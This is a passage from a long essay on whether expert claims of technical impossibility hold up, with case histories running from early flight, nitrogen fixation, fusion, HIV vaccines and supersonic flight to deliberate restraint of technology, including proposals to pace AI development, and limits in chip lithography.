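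Newcomb's geometry is correct, but it rules out much less than he supposed. Lift grows with the square of speed as well as with wing area, so a machine of twice the size can support itself by flying about 41% faster. The law also applies only to machines of the same design, and Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could make a large machine by joining many small ones together. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true", and asked only how anyone would combine the small machines' forces.

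Newcomb's second objection was about landing. He argued that an aeroplane stays up only while it moves, so a pilot who slowed down would fall, and any engine failure would be fatal. He did not think any inventor had put a workable answer on paper. But Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had landed gliders many times before he died in a glider crash in 1896.

The New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac. The editorial is famous for estimating that success might take "from one million to ten million years". It based this on a half-joking analogy with evolution. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to learn to fly well, mathematicians and mechanics working with inert materials would need far longer. The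 editorial also made a more serious engineering point, that small departures from the plans, harmless in most machines, would be fatal in Langley's.

Orville and Wilbur Wright, both bicycle makers, had seen Newcomb's scaling law at work as boys, when they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. As adults they saw the problem differently. In a lecture reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur divided the difficulties into wings, power, and balance and steering, and judged that engineers had already solved the first two to some extent. In 1893 a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, then crashed because its operators could not control it. Lilienthal had steered by shifting his body, but in five years he had spent only about five hours in the air. Langley's machine failed even though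 its engine gave about 52 horsepower, more than four times what the Wrights would need.

The brothers therefore began with control. They twisted the wings so that the two sides met the wind at different angles, which let the pilot use the wind to restore balance. In gliding trials in 1901, they found that the wings were a bigger problem than they had thought, because their new glider had barely a third of the lift that the published tables predicted. They built their own testing apparatus and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with a new machine. This practice answered Newcomb's point about landing, since a pilot who can glide can land safely without an engine.

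No manufacturer would supply a suitable motor, so the brothers and their mechanic built one and had it running six weeks after they began the design. It produced 12 horsepower instead of the 8 they had planned for, which allowed them to strengthen the frame. They designed the propellers as wings travelling in a spiral and calculated their shape from the wing measurements. The propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier builders had achieved. On 17 December 1903, 69 days after the editorial, the machine flew four times, with the longest flight lasting 59 seconds. It still could not turn reliably, and the Wrights did not think they had a practical aeroplane until the autumn of 1905, when they flew 24 miles in a single flight.

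Later writers have oversimplified Newcomb's claim. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* said he had dismissed the flying machine as "a mechanical absurdity". He had in fact claimed that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and force could make a "practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances through the air", and he allowed that a new discovery might change this. This qualification does not excuse him in the way it may excuse Rutherford, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were already known. Newcomb had considered only electricity and steam as sources of power, and he thought a metal sheet was necessary. The Wrights instead used two cloth-covered wings, one above the other, braced with struts and wires. As with Bickerton's mistaken calculation about rockets, a careful reader could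 have found much of the answer in print.

Newcomb was still arguing against flying machines in 1906, when the Wrights had been flying for more than two years. He assembled the book's chapter, published that year, from his 1901 article and another that *The Independent* had printed in October 1903. *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the Wrights' reception, gives verdicts like his as one reason Americans doubted the reports of their flights.

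After the disappointing trials of 1901, Wilbur Wright predicted that people would fly some day but not in his and Orville's lifetime, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Orville remembered him saying it would take a thousand years. Wilbur knew the obstacles better than almost anyone alive, but he was wrong in either version, since the brothers flew a powered airplane in 1903.

### Nitrogen from the air

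The nitrogen case is different because the expert who gave the warning also called for a workaround. In his 1898 presidential address to the British Association, the British chemist William Crookes argued that the number of people who ate bread was growing faster than the supply of wheat. By his calculation, the land still available for wheat would meet the growth in demand only until 1931. After that, farmers would need higher yields, and therefore more nitrogen. Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops cannot use it until something splits its tightly bound pairs of atoms and "fixes" the nitrogen in a compound. The main mineral source was sodium nitrate from Chile. Crookes estimated that raising yields to the level he wanted would take 12 million tons a year, roughly ten times what Chile then exported, and he did not think the deposits could last at that rate.

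William Crookes asked chemists to fix nitrogen from the air and had in mind using an electric arc, which makes nitrogen and oxygen combine. He calculated that the product would cost £26 a ton with electricity from coal, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate, but that cheap power from Niagara Falls might bring the cost down to £5. Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde made the arc process work commercially in Norway in 1905. It used so much electricity that it suited only places with very cheap hydroelectric power, and the industry later abandoned it.

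Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, took another route and combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks ammonia down. In measurements published in 1905, at about 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure, only around one part in ten thousand of the gas became ammonia, and Haber concluded that the prospects were poor. The solution was to combine three partial remedies. High pressure favours ammonia, because the reaction turns four volumes of gas into two. A good catalyst lets the reaction run at a lower temperature, where less ammonia breaks down. A small yield per pass is enough if the operator removes the ammonia each time and recirculates the remaining gas. In July 1909 Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed the German chemical company BASF a bench-top apparatus that made ammonia continuously at nearly 200 atmospheres.

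BASF still had to turn this into an industry. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, one of the rarest metals, and Alwin Mittasch's team ran thousands of tests before settling on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the steel reactors and removed the carbon that made them strong, and the reactors burst. Carl Bosch, the engineer in charge, lined the steel shell with soft iron, which has little carbon to lose, and drilled holes through the shell to let the hydrogen escape, so he didn't need a better steel. The first factory opened at Oppau in 1913, fifteen years after the speech.

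Crookes correctly predicted that chemists would learn to take nitrogen from the air, but he was wrong about which method would win. The wheat shortage he expected never came, because farmers in the Americas and Australia brought far more land under wheat than he had allowed for, mostly with little or no synthetic nitrogen. In 1931 the world had a glut of wheat, and the Chilean nitrate deposits had not run out. The ammonia process later became essential to feeding a much larger population, but accounts that describe it as a last-minute rescue are wrong.

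### Why the list of fallen barriers misleads

These cases are famous because the barriers fell. When an expert calls something impossible and it stays impossible, people have little reason to repeat the remark.

Lists of failed predictions include only Newcomb's verdict on the aeroplane, but his essays also contain judgements that turned out well. He sided with the scientists who had rightly ridiculed a Congress-funded attempt to make rain in Texas by setting off explosives in the sky. He rejected a scheme to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure, and more than a century later no such balloon carries passengers. He also doubted that airships would ever carry ordinary passengers and freight, and apart from a few decades of Zeppelins they have not. These few judgements from one man are a tiny sample.

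A collection of failed predictions cannot show how often experts are wrong, however many examples it contains, because it leaves out the predictions that held up. It would contain the same number of stories if experts had declared fifty goals impossible and been wrong about ten (right 80% of the time) as if they had declared only twelve impossible and been wrong about ten (right 17% of the time). Science News offers its ten cases as failures of imagination, and they illustrate that well. They are weaker still as evidence about technology, because only nuclear energy concerns something people wanted to build for industrial use. Most of the others concern what scientists could observe or explain.

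Selection also distorts how quickly obstacles seem to fall. Sceptics may dismiss a project for decades, but people usually remember the last dismissal because it makes the best story. If 49 sceptics speak at random times in the 50 years before a success, the last will speak, on average, one year before it. An interval of 69 days between an editorial and a flight is therefore almost no evidence of how long an obstacle usually lasts. Inventors had been working seriously on powered flight for decades before 1903, so a forecaster who counted from the first serious attempts would get a much longer interval. People who score old technology forecasts try to avoid both errors by collecting the predictions before they check the outcomes.

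### What the cases still refute

The optimist can correctly reply that nobody needs a fair sample to refute a rule that allows no exceptions. If someone argues that something will not happen because experts say it is impossible, one aeroplane is enough to show that the inference is invalid. This matters where a single mistake would be very harmful, because it is then enough to know that even the people best placed to judge make such mistakes, as Wilbur Wright's forecast shows.

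Most careful sceptics, however, claim only that an expert's "no" makes success less likely, and a counterexample does not refute that. In the first of the two imaginary worlds above, experts who say no are right four times out of five, but they are still wrong in ten cases. Newcomb was wrong about the aeroplane, but he was right to make the corresponding point against the optimists of his day. He warned that having seen many wonders does not entitle anyone to conclude that nothing is impossible.

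The three cases don't justify discounting an expert whose reasons cover only the known routes, because most correct verdicts have the same limitation. Rutherford's reasons covered only bombardment with charged particles, and Newcomb's covered only enlarged copies of a single design. But Newcomb also rejected the airless balloon because no known substance would withstand the pressure, and that verdict has held. Asking which routes an expert has considered shows where a workaround might come from, but not whether one exists or whether anyone will find it in time.

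## Case histories of barriers that have held

Sceptics' famous examples are no more representative than the optimists'. People cite fusion power and the HIV vaccine because neither has arrived. Such cases can still show why some obstacles last despite plenty of money and talent. Some have lasted because nobody knew how to overcome them, others because overcoming them cost more than customers would pay or because people decided against the technology, and often these causes were combined.

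### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only in a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated the conditions a plasma would have to meet to produce useful power. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) rederives his result and compares it with decades of measurements.

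Fusion power depends on collisions between nuclei, so it grows with the square of their density, n. The heat stored in the plasma is proportional to n times the temperature, T. If that heat leaks away over a time τ, the rate of loss is proportional to nT/τ. Fusion can replace the lost heat only if nτ exceeds a minimum that depends on the temperature. Between roughly 100 and 200 million degrees, the reaction rate rises approximately as T², and the condition simplifies to a minimum value for n × T × τ, which physicists call the triple product. Engineers can trade density against time, using magnets to hold a thin plasma for seconds or lasers to crush a dense one for less than a billionth of a second. Both approaches still need high temperatures, because below about 50 million degrees a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates more energy than its reactions return to it, however well it is confined.

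Progress was fast at first. In 1969 the Soviet T-3, an early tokamak (a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber), reached a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶, in the field's usual units. In February 1995 the TFTR tokamak at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, nearly 40,000 times as much, or a doubling every 20 months. The tables in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) show that no tokamak beat that figure in the next thirty years. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, should reach 7.4 × 10²¹. Extending the trend in 1995 would have put that level at about 2000, but Wurzel and Hsu's table gives 2039.

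The triple product somewhat exaggerates the stagnation. TFTR set its record with a plasma hotter than is useful, and in 1997 the JET tokamak in Britain came closer to breaking even with a lower triple product. Its fusion power was about 0.7 times the power heating the plasma, still the best ratio for any tokamak. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, released more energy in total but at ratios below 0.4, because its operators were practising long pulses for ITER. The only larger tokamak finished in those decades, JT-60SA in Japan, made its first plasma in October 2023 and does not use tritium. The obstacle had also become partly financial. Wurzel and Hsu report that people commonly blame the slowdown on cost, which had reached $3.5 billion for one American laser facility and more than $25 billion for ITER.

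That laser facility, the National Ignition Facility in California, was the first to break even. On 5 December 2022 it got 1.5 times as much energy out of a fuel capsule as its lasers had delivered, and by April 2025 it had raised the ratio to 4.13. These ratios count only the laser energy that reaches the target, about two megajoules, and the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver it. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical power plant would need a ratio of about 100 with lasers, or about 20 with magnets.

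The best-funded private project is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. It uses a newer type of superconductor to make stronger magnets, so the machine can be much smaller than ITER. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a company publication, reports that outside experts had doubted only the magnets, and that the company has since tested 13 of the main production coils. In August 2026 the company expected to start operating SPARC within months and to pass breakeven later. It had raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has attracted, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). It planned to supply the grid from its first power plant in the early 2030s.

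ITER's builders installed the seventh of nine sections of its chamber in November 2026. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts them about six months ahead of schedule, but that schedule dates only from 2024. In 2021, Wurzel and Hsu listed 2035 as the date for ITER's main results. In 2025 they listed 2039, so the results were still fourteen years away. Over the same period, SPARC's date slipped from 2025 to 2027.

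A fusion plant must also do more than achieve energy gain. Its materials must survive intense bombardment by neutrons, which carry 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion. It must also make its own tritium, which is rare in nature and has a half-life of 12.3 years. Dozens of companies are trying different designs, but most depend on tritium, so they are not fully independent routes to fusion power. Other fuels would reduce the problem but require a much higher triple product. After more than seventy years, fusion power counts as delayed, and countries that wanted low-carbon electricity have got it from other sources.

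### A vaccine against HIV

On 23 April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began in 1987. No vaccine had reached the market by late 2026, even though funders spent more than $800 million a year on the search throughout the 2010s.

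Much of the delay comes from the biology of HIV. Vaccine designers usually copy the immune response of people who recover from a disease, but almost nobody clears HIV unaided, so they have had no model to copy. The virus mutates quickly, and sugars taken from the patient's own cells cover its surface and hide it from antibodies. Within days of infection it inserts its genes into long-lived cells, so a vaccine has to stop nearly all the virus at the start, whereas many successful vaccines only help the body control an infection.

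Large trials of HIV vaccines have mostly failed. Merck stopped one in 2007 after finding more infections among some vaccinated men than among those given a placebo. In 2009 a trial with more than 16,000 volunteers in Thailand found 31% fewer infections in the vaccinated group, too small an effect for a licence. Researchers adapted that vaccine for South Africa and tested it there, but ended the trial in 2020 because the vaccine gave no protection. Johnson & Johnson's candidate failed in two more trials, which ended in 2021 and 2023.

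Drug developers did much better than vaccine developers. Combination treatment turned HIV into a manageable disease from 1996, and in 2012 American regulators approved a daily pill that prevents infection. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young African women who received twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir caught the virus, and American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. A prediction in 1984 that medicine would be able to prevent HIV would have come true after 28 years, but there is still no vaccine. Drugs serve only part of a vaccine's purpose, because people have to keep taking them and somebody has to keep paying for them.

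### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde shows that a technology can overcome its technical obstacle and still go out of use. Britain and France agreed to build it in 1962, expecting to spend roughly £150 million, and had spent more than £1 billion by the time it entered service in 1976. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but airlines flew only 14 of the aircraft, and the last commercial flight landed in October 2003.

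Concorde's economics were poor for physical reasons. At cruising speed, its wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. It burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 that carried four times as many people. It also made a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Airlines dropped their options on more than 70 Concordes. British Airways later made an operating profit on its small fleet, but only because taxpayers had covered the cost of development.

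Companies trying to build new supersonic aircraft have struggled to raise money as well as to reduce noise. The American company Aerion closed in 2021 when it could not finance its supersonic business jet. Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and found that, at the right height and speed, the boom bends back upwards before it reaches the ground. This works only up to about 1.3 times the speed of sound. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Boom still has to develop an engine and a full-size airliner. In December 2025 it announced that it would fund them partly by selling a version of the engine to generate electricity for data centres.

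No airline has offered supersonic flights since 2003, so the service counts as halted. This does not contradict Bostrom's completion conjecture, because people obtained the capability in 1976. Still, anyone who forecast in 1970 that supersonic travel would be routine by 2000 was wrong.

### Drug discovery

Drug discovery continued, but it grew steadily more expensive for sixty years. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that American regulators approved fewer and fewer new drugs for every billion dollars the industry spent on research. Adjusted for inflation, the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

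Over the same period, chemists became able to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules, and reading DNA became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and colleagues proposed several reasons why these improvements had not helped. Each new drug has to compete with every good drug already on sale, and most of those are now cheap. Regulators grow more cautious after each safety scandal and seldom relax afterwards. Companies had also come to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which may predict poorly what a drug will do in a patient. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Jim Bosley, 2016) calculated that a small loss of accuracy in such predictions can cancel out a tenfold or even a hundredfold increase in the number of molecules screened. As with Amdahl's law, speeding up the steps that were already fast did little for the whole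 process.

The decline stopped in about 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had begun to rise modestly. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Human genetics contributed to the recovery by helping companies choose better targets. Companies also turned to rare diseases and to cancers with a known mutation, where trials can be smaller and competing drugs are fewer. That is partly a change of goal, and the number of approvals doesn't measure whether the new drugs matter as much to patients as the old ones did.

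Eroom's law, the long-term rise in the cost of developing a new drug, is a clear case of an obstacle that people overcome only by spending more and more. For decades, companies kept the supply of new drugs roughly level by increasing their research budgets, so the obstacle was visible in the cost per drug but not in the number of approvals. Even someone tracking the cost in 2009 could not have known that the trend was about to turn.

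### Technologies that people decided against

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, examines three: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

Nuclear power is the best-documented case. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames safety rules that grew stricter every year and often changed during construction. As of 2023, the United States had completed no reactor begun after 1978, apart from two units in Georgia begun in 2013. Heninger estimates that if nuclear plants built under better rules replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, it would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and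 avoid thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost nothing in direct costs. The estimate also assumes that better rules would make nuclear power much cheaper, which is the disputed point. Higher interest rates in the 1970s and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also contributed to the decline.

The comparison between countries is stronger evidence that choice mattered. The physics is the same everywhere, but France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. In the United States, nuclear power was delayed, and coal and gas filled the gap. Such decisions can also be reversed. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that governments are now weakening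 nuclear regulation to supply electricity for AI.

Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit by mid-century at about a thousand times as much. Scientists long avoided writing about the idea, publishing only one or two papers a year until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opponents prevented both of the outdoor experiments that researchers tried to run between 2010 and 2023. Governments lack the evidence of safety they would want before going ahead, partly because activists and most climate scientists oppose the research that could provide it.

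Heninger's figure for the benefit assumes that the method works about as well as its supporters expect, which nobody has tested outdoors. People have chosen to stop the technology at the research stage, and if they went further, they might find that it is also technically difficult. The restraint may also be weakening. A CleanTechnica opinion article (2026) complains that private companies such as Stardust are now pursuing geoengineering without any governance.

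In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This can show within two months whether the vaccine works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the ordinary route. AI Impacts estimates that faster challenge trials would have saved two months, or six if researchers had skipped the usual preparation and exposed volunteers directly to sick people. Two very rough calculations put the number of American deaths that a two-month gain would have avoided at about 20,000 and about 100,000. Heninger traces the caution to the ethics boards that approve medical research, because people blame them for trials that go wrong but rarely praise them for trials that go well. Pfizer and Moderna instead ran conventional trials,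 which took about four months and served the same purpose somewhat later.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies the main weakness of all three cases, which is that it is often unclear who would have collected the gains. Society as a whole loses when a country burns coal instead of uranium, but much of the loss is in public health, which no electricity company can sell. These cases therefore show less about what happens when a firm or government expects to collect all the gains. The essay also describes how a ban on use can slow invention. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, and when utilities stopped ordering them, engineers lost the practice that had been lowering the cost.

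The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for 250 years, and the Soviet Union abandoned an early computer network. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

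Maas argues that historians and forecasters underestimate restraint because unbuilt machines get little attention, and because people assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked. This selection bias runs opposite to the one that makes fallen barriers famous. His own list is also selective, since he searched for cases of restraint and did not count the tempting technologies that people went on to build. He concedes that the motives for restraint are hard to separate. For example, nuclear-powered aircraft were both dangerous and very expensive, and either reason might have been enough to end them.

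### Slowing AI on purpose

Some people who build advanced AI now want it held back by choice, at least for a while, as other technologies have been. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

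Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation. Companies at the frontier would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

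Such a wait would slow progress more if progress were already fast. If each generation of models takes a year to build and the wait is added on, a delay of 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle by 16% to 25%. If automated research shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make it three or four times as long. The rule would therefore slow progress only a little at a moderate pace, but a lot in a sudden acceleration, which is the case its supporters fear most. It would have less effect if companies could do much of the work on the next model during the wait.

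The rule also addresses a difference between AI and nuclear power. An electricity company learns to build cheaper reactors by building and selling more of them, so blocking sales slows the learning. An AI company can use a model it hasn't released to develop a better one. Limiting only the release of models would therefore slow AI less than limits on construction slowed reactors.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call in September, which fits that suspicion but also fits a sincere and widely shared worry. Other critics doubt that Anthropic will restrain itself. In a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, they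 accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers pointed out that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that expects its rivals to carry on has good reason to drop such a commitment, and this is also the best argument for a law that binds all of them.

An older objection is that restraint by careful developers gives the lead to careless ones. Maas thought in 2022 that this was too pessimistic as a general rule but that AI would be a hard case. Past restraint was easier when a technology took many years of work to become useful, or when a single institution controlled it. Neither is true of AI, which already earns money at each stage and has several competing developers. A reader commenting on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay about such precedents, argued similarly that a company can train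 and deploy an AI system within a year, so policymakers will be less supportive of strict rules than they were for nuclear power. The plan was still a proposal in early December 2026, so restraint on AI has been attempted but cannot yet count as a barrier that has held.

### Whether these technologies are merely late

An optimist can reply that none of these cases contradicts the claim that obstacles give way. No law of physics forbids fusion power or an HIV vaccine, work on both continues, and either might succeed within ten years. The claim may well be right about what will happen eventually.

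However, most decisions depend on when a technology will arrive. After the oil crisis of 1973, France needed another source of electricity. Fusion was then improving faster than almost any other technology, and a planner who trusted the trend could have argued for waiting. France instead built fission reactors, which already worked. If the first fusion plant opens in the early 2030s, as its developers intend, the optimists of 1973 will have been right about fusion, but waiting for it would have left France short of electricity for about sixty years.

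How long a barrier has held is some evidence of how long it will last. The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed that if a forecaster knows only that something has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). Counting from Lawson's paper of 1955, the wait for fusion has lasted 71 years, which gives a 12% chance of success in the next ten. For the HIV vaccine, counting from 1984, the chance is 19%. This rule is crude, and a forecaster who knows more should depart from it. Thirteen tested magnets are a good reason to put fusion well above 12%, but the failed HIV trials give no comparable reason to raise the vaccine's figure.

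The meaning of "late" also depends on why the barrier held. If the obstacle was technical difficulty, it falls when someone makes a discovery, which no one can schedule. If it was cost, it may fall gradually as cheaper methods or richer customers appear, and forecasters can watch the price. If it was a choice, people can reverse it by a vote or a signature, so it is less dependable than a law of physics. Even then, the technology may take years to return because skills and suppliers have gone. The two reactors in Georgia, begun in 2013, were still starting up ten years later.

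People who want to slow AI need the barrier to hold only long enough to make the systems safe. An optimist who replies that somebody will eventually build advanced AI is not disagreeing with them.

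## Sixty years of predicted limits to computer chips

The computer chip is as famous for its success as fusion power is for its delays, so neither is a typical case. The chip is better evidence in one respect, because engineers have published predictions since the 1970s about where its progress would stop. Anyone can now check those predictions, including the ones that were right.

The usual measure of progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore first stated a version of it in 1965, when he was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. His main interest was cost. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper until defects spoiled too many chips, and better manufacturing kept raising that limit. According to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the lithography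 specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum, Moore drew a line through five data points and predicted that chips would go from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components.

In that year Moore made a second forecast, which he later assessed in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). He had calculated that part of the growth came from removing unused space between components, and that the newest memory chips had none left. He therefore expected growth to slow from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, but not until about 1980, because he knew that Intel was working on two larger memory chips of the same kind. Stray particles from the packaging turned out to corrupt the data in such chips, Intel never sold the larger ones, and the slowdown began at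 once. His calculation alone would have been more accurate, and Moore decided that he had been working from "too much information".

### How light prints a chip

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and use optical lithography to pattern each layer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist and shine light onto it through a patterned plate called a mask. They then wash away the exposed resist and use the rest as a stencil for adding or removing material. Halving the width of the printed lines makes room for four times as many transistors.

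The Rayleigh formula gives the smallest feature that a lens can print:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ covers nearly everything else, including the quality of the resist and how tightly the factory controls the process. To print smaller features, engineers can use light of a shorter wavelength, build a bigger lens or reduce k₁.

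A bigger lens has a drawback, which a second formula describes:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

The depth of focus is how far the wafer's surface can be from the ideal height before the image blurs. Doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest printable feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter.

### The limit of 1.44 micrometres

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Rebecca Henderson, then at MIT, used these formulas to reconstruct the limit that experts believed in during the late 1970s. She had interviewed more than a hundred people in the lithography business and gathered data on every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986. The experts took k₁ to be 1 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167. The machines of the day used light of 436 nanometres (nm), and 436/0.167 gives a smallest feature of about 2,600 nm, or 2.6 micrometres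 (µm). The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was about 240 nm, which gives 1.44 µm. (Henderson calls this the "i-line", but the i-line is light of 365 nm, which would have given a limit of about 2.2 µm and made the forecast even less accurate.) X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so the industry expected one or the other to replace optical lithography before 1990.

The aperture of 0.167 came largely from the habits of chip factories rather than from optics. Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With k₁ at 1 and k₂ at 0.5, this requires 0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA, where NA is the aperture. The wavelength cancels, and NA is 0.5/3, or 0.167. The figure also seemed plausible because the leading machines focused light with mirrors, which were hard to build with a larger aperture, and experts thought the science of glass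 lenses was too mature to offer much more.

All of this changed within about ten years. Machines with glass lenses came onto the market in 1978, and the Japanese camera makers Nikon and Canon then entered the business and designed much better lenses. Chip manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the resolution. Changing the ratio of depth of focus to resolution from 3 to 1 in the calculation raises the largest usable aperture to 0.5 and lowers the limit for 240 nm light to 0.48 µm. Better resists and tighter control also reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With k₁ at 0.5, the same light can print features of 0.24 µm. By 1994 experts put the limit at around 0.2 µm, a seventh of the earlier figure.

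The Rayleigh formula was correct throughout, but forecasters put the wrong numbers into it. Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had made those numbers seem fixed by nature, which led to "levels of current performance being mistaken for absolute limits". She adds that if X-rays had arrived on schedule, historians would have said that the physics of light made their arrival inevitable.

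Henderson picked this industry because its technology had lasted unexpectedly long, so her study explains how such a mistake happens but cannot show how common it is. Her own paper contains another example, since it took the 0.2 µm limit to imply that some other method would replace light for the most advanced chips within three or four years, and none did.

### Why X-rays and electron beams did not take over

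Researchers used electron beams to draw finer lines than light could print before the chip industry wanted lines that fine. *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (Pease, 2005) dates electron-beam lines narrower than 100 nm to 1960 and a 10 nm feature to 1963. If resolution had been the only requirement, optical lithography would have been obsolete before Intel was founded in 1968.

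Speed was the other requirement. An optical machine prints a whole pattern at once, while an electron beam draws it piece by piece. Rothschild reported in *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* (2010) that the best optical machines printed 200 wafer layers an hour. Electron-beam machines printed less than one, and designers of newer versions hoped for five to seven. X-ray printing was faster but needed very expensive X-ray sources. Its masks also had to be the same size as the finished pattern, which made them fragile and hard to make accurately. Optical masks could be about five times larger than the pattern because the lens shrank the image.

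Optical lithography also kept improving while both methods were being developed. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 µm, which would have been a clear advance in 1980. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to print features as small as about 0.1 µm to be worth buying. According to *Limits of Lithography* (2001), no rival had won because another small improvement to the optical system had always cost less than replacing it. Pease thought a new method had to be ten times better than the established one. IBM alone had put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography.

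This history offers evidence both for and against the argument that technical obstacles are usually overcome. People who predicted that optical lithography would stop at 1.4 µm were wrong, but people who relied on a particular workaround were also wrong.

### Water, double printing and extreme ultraviolet light

In 1995, Moore doubted that conventional optics could print features smaller than 0.18 µm. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the materials were the problem. Smaller features would require light of a wavelength that almost every substance absorbs, so nobody would be able to make a lens for it.

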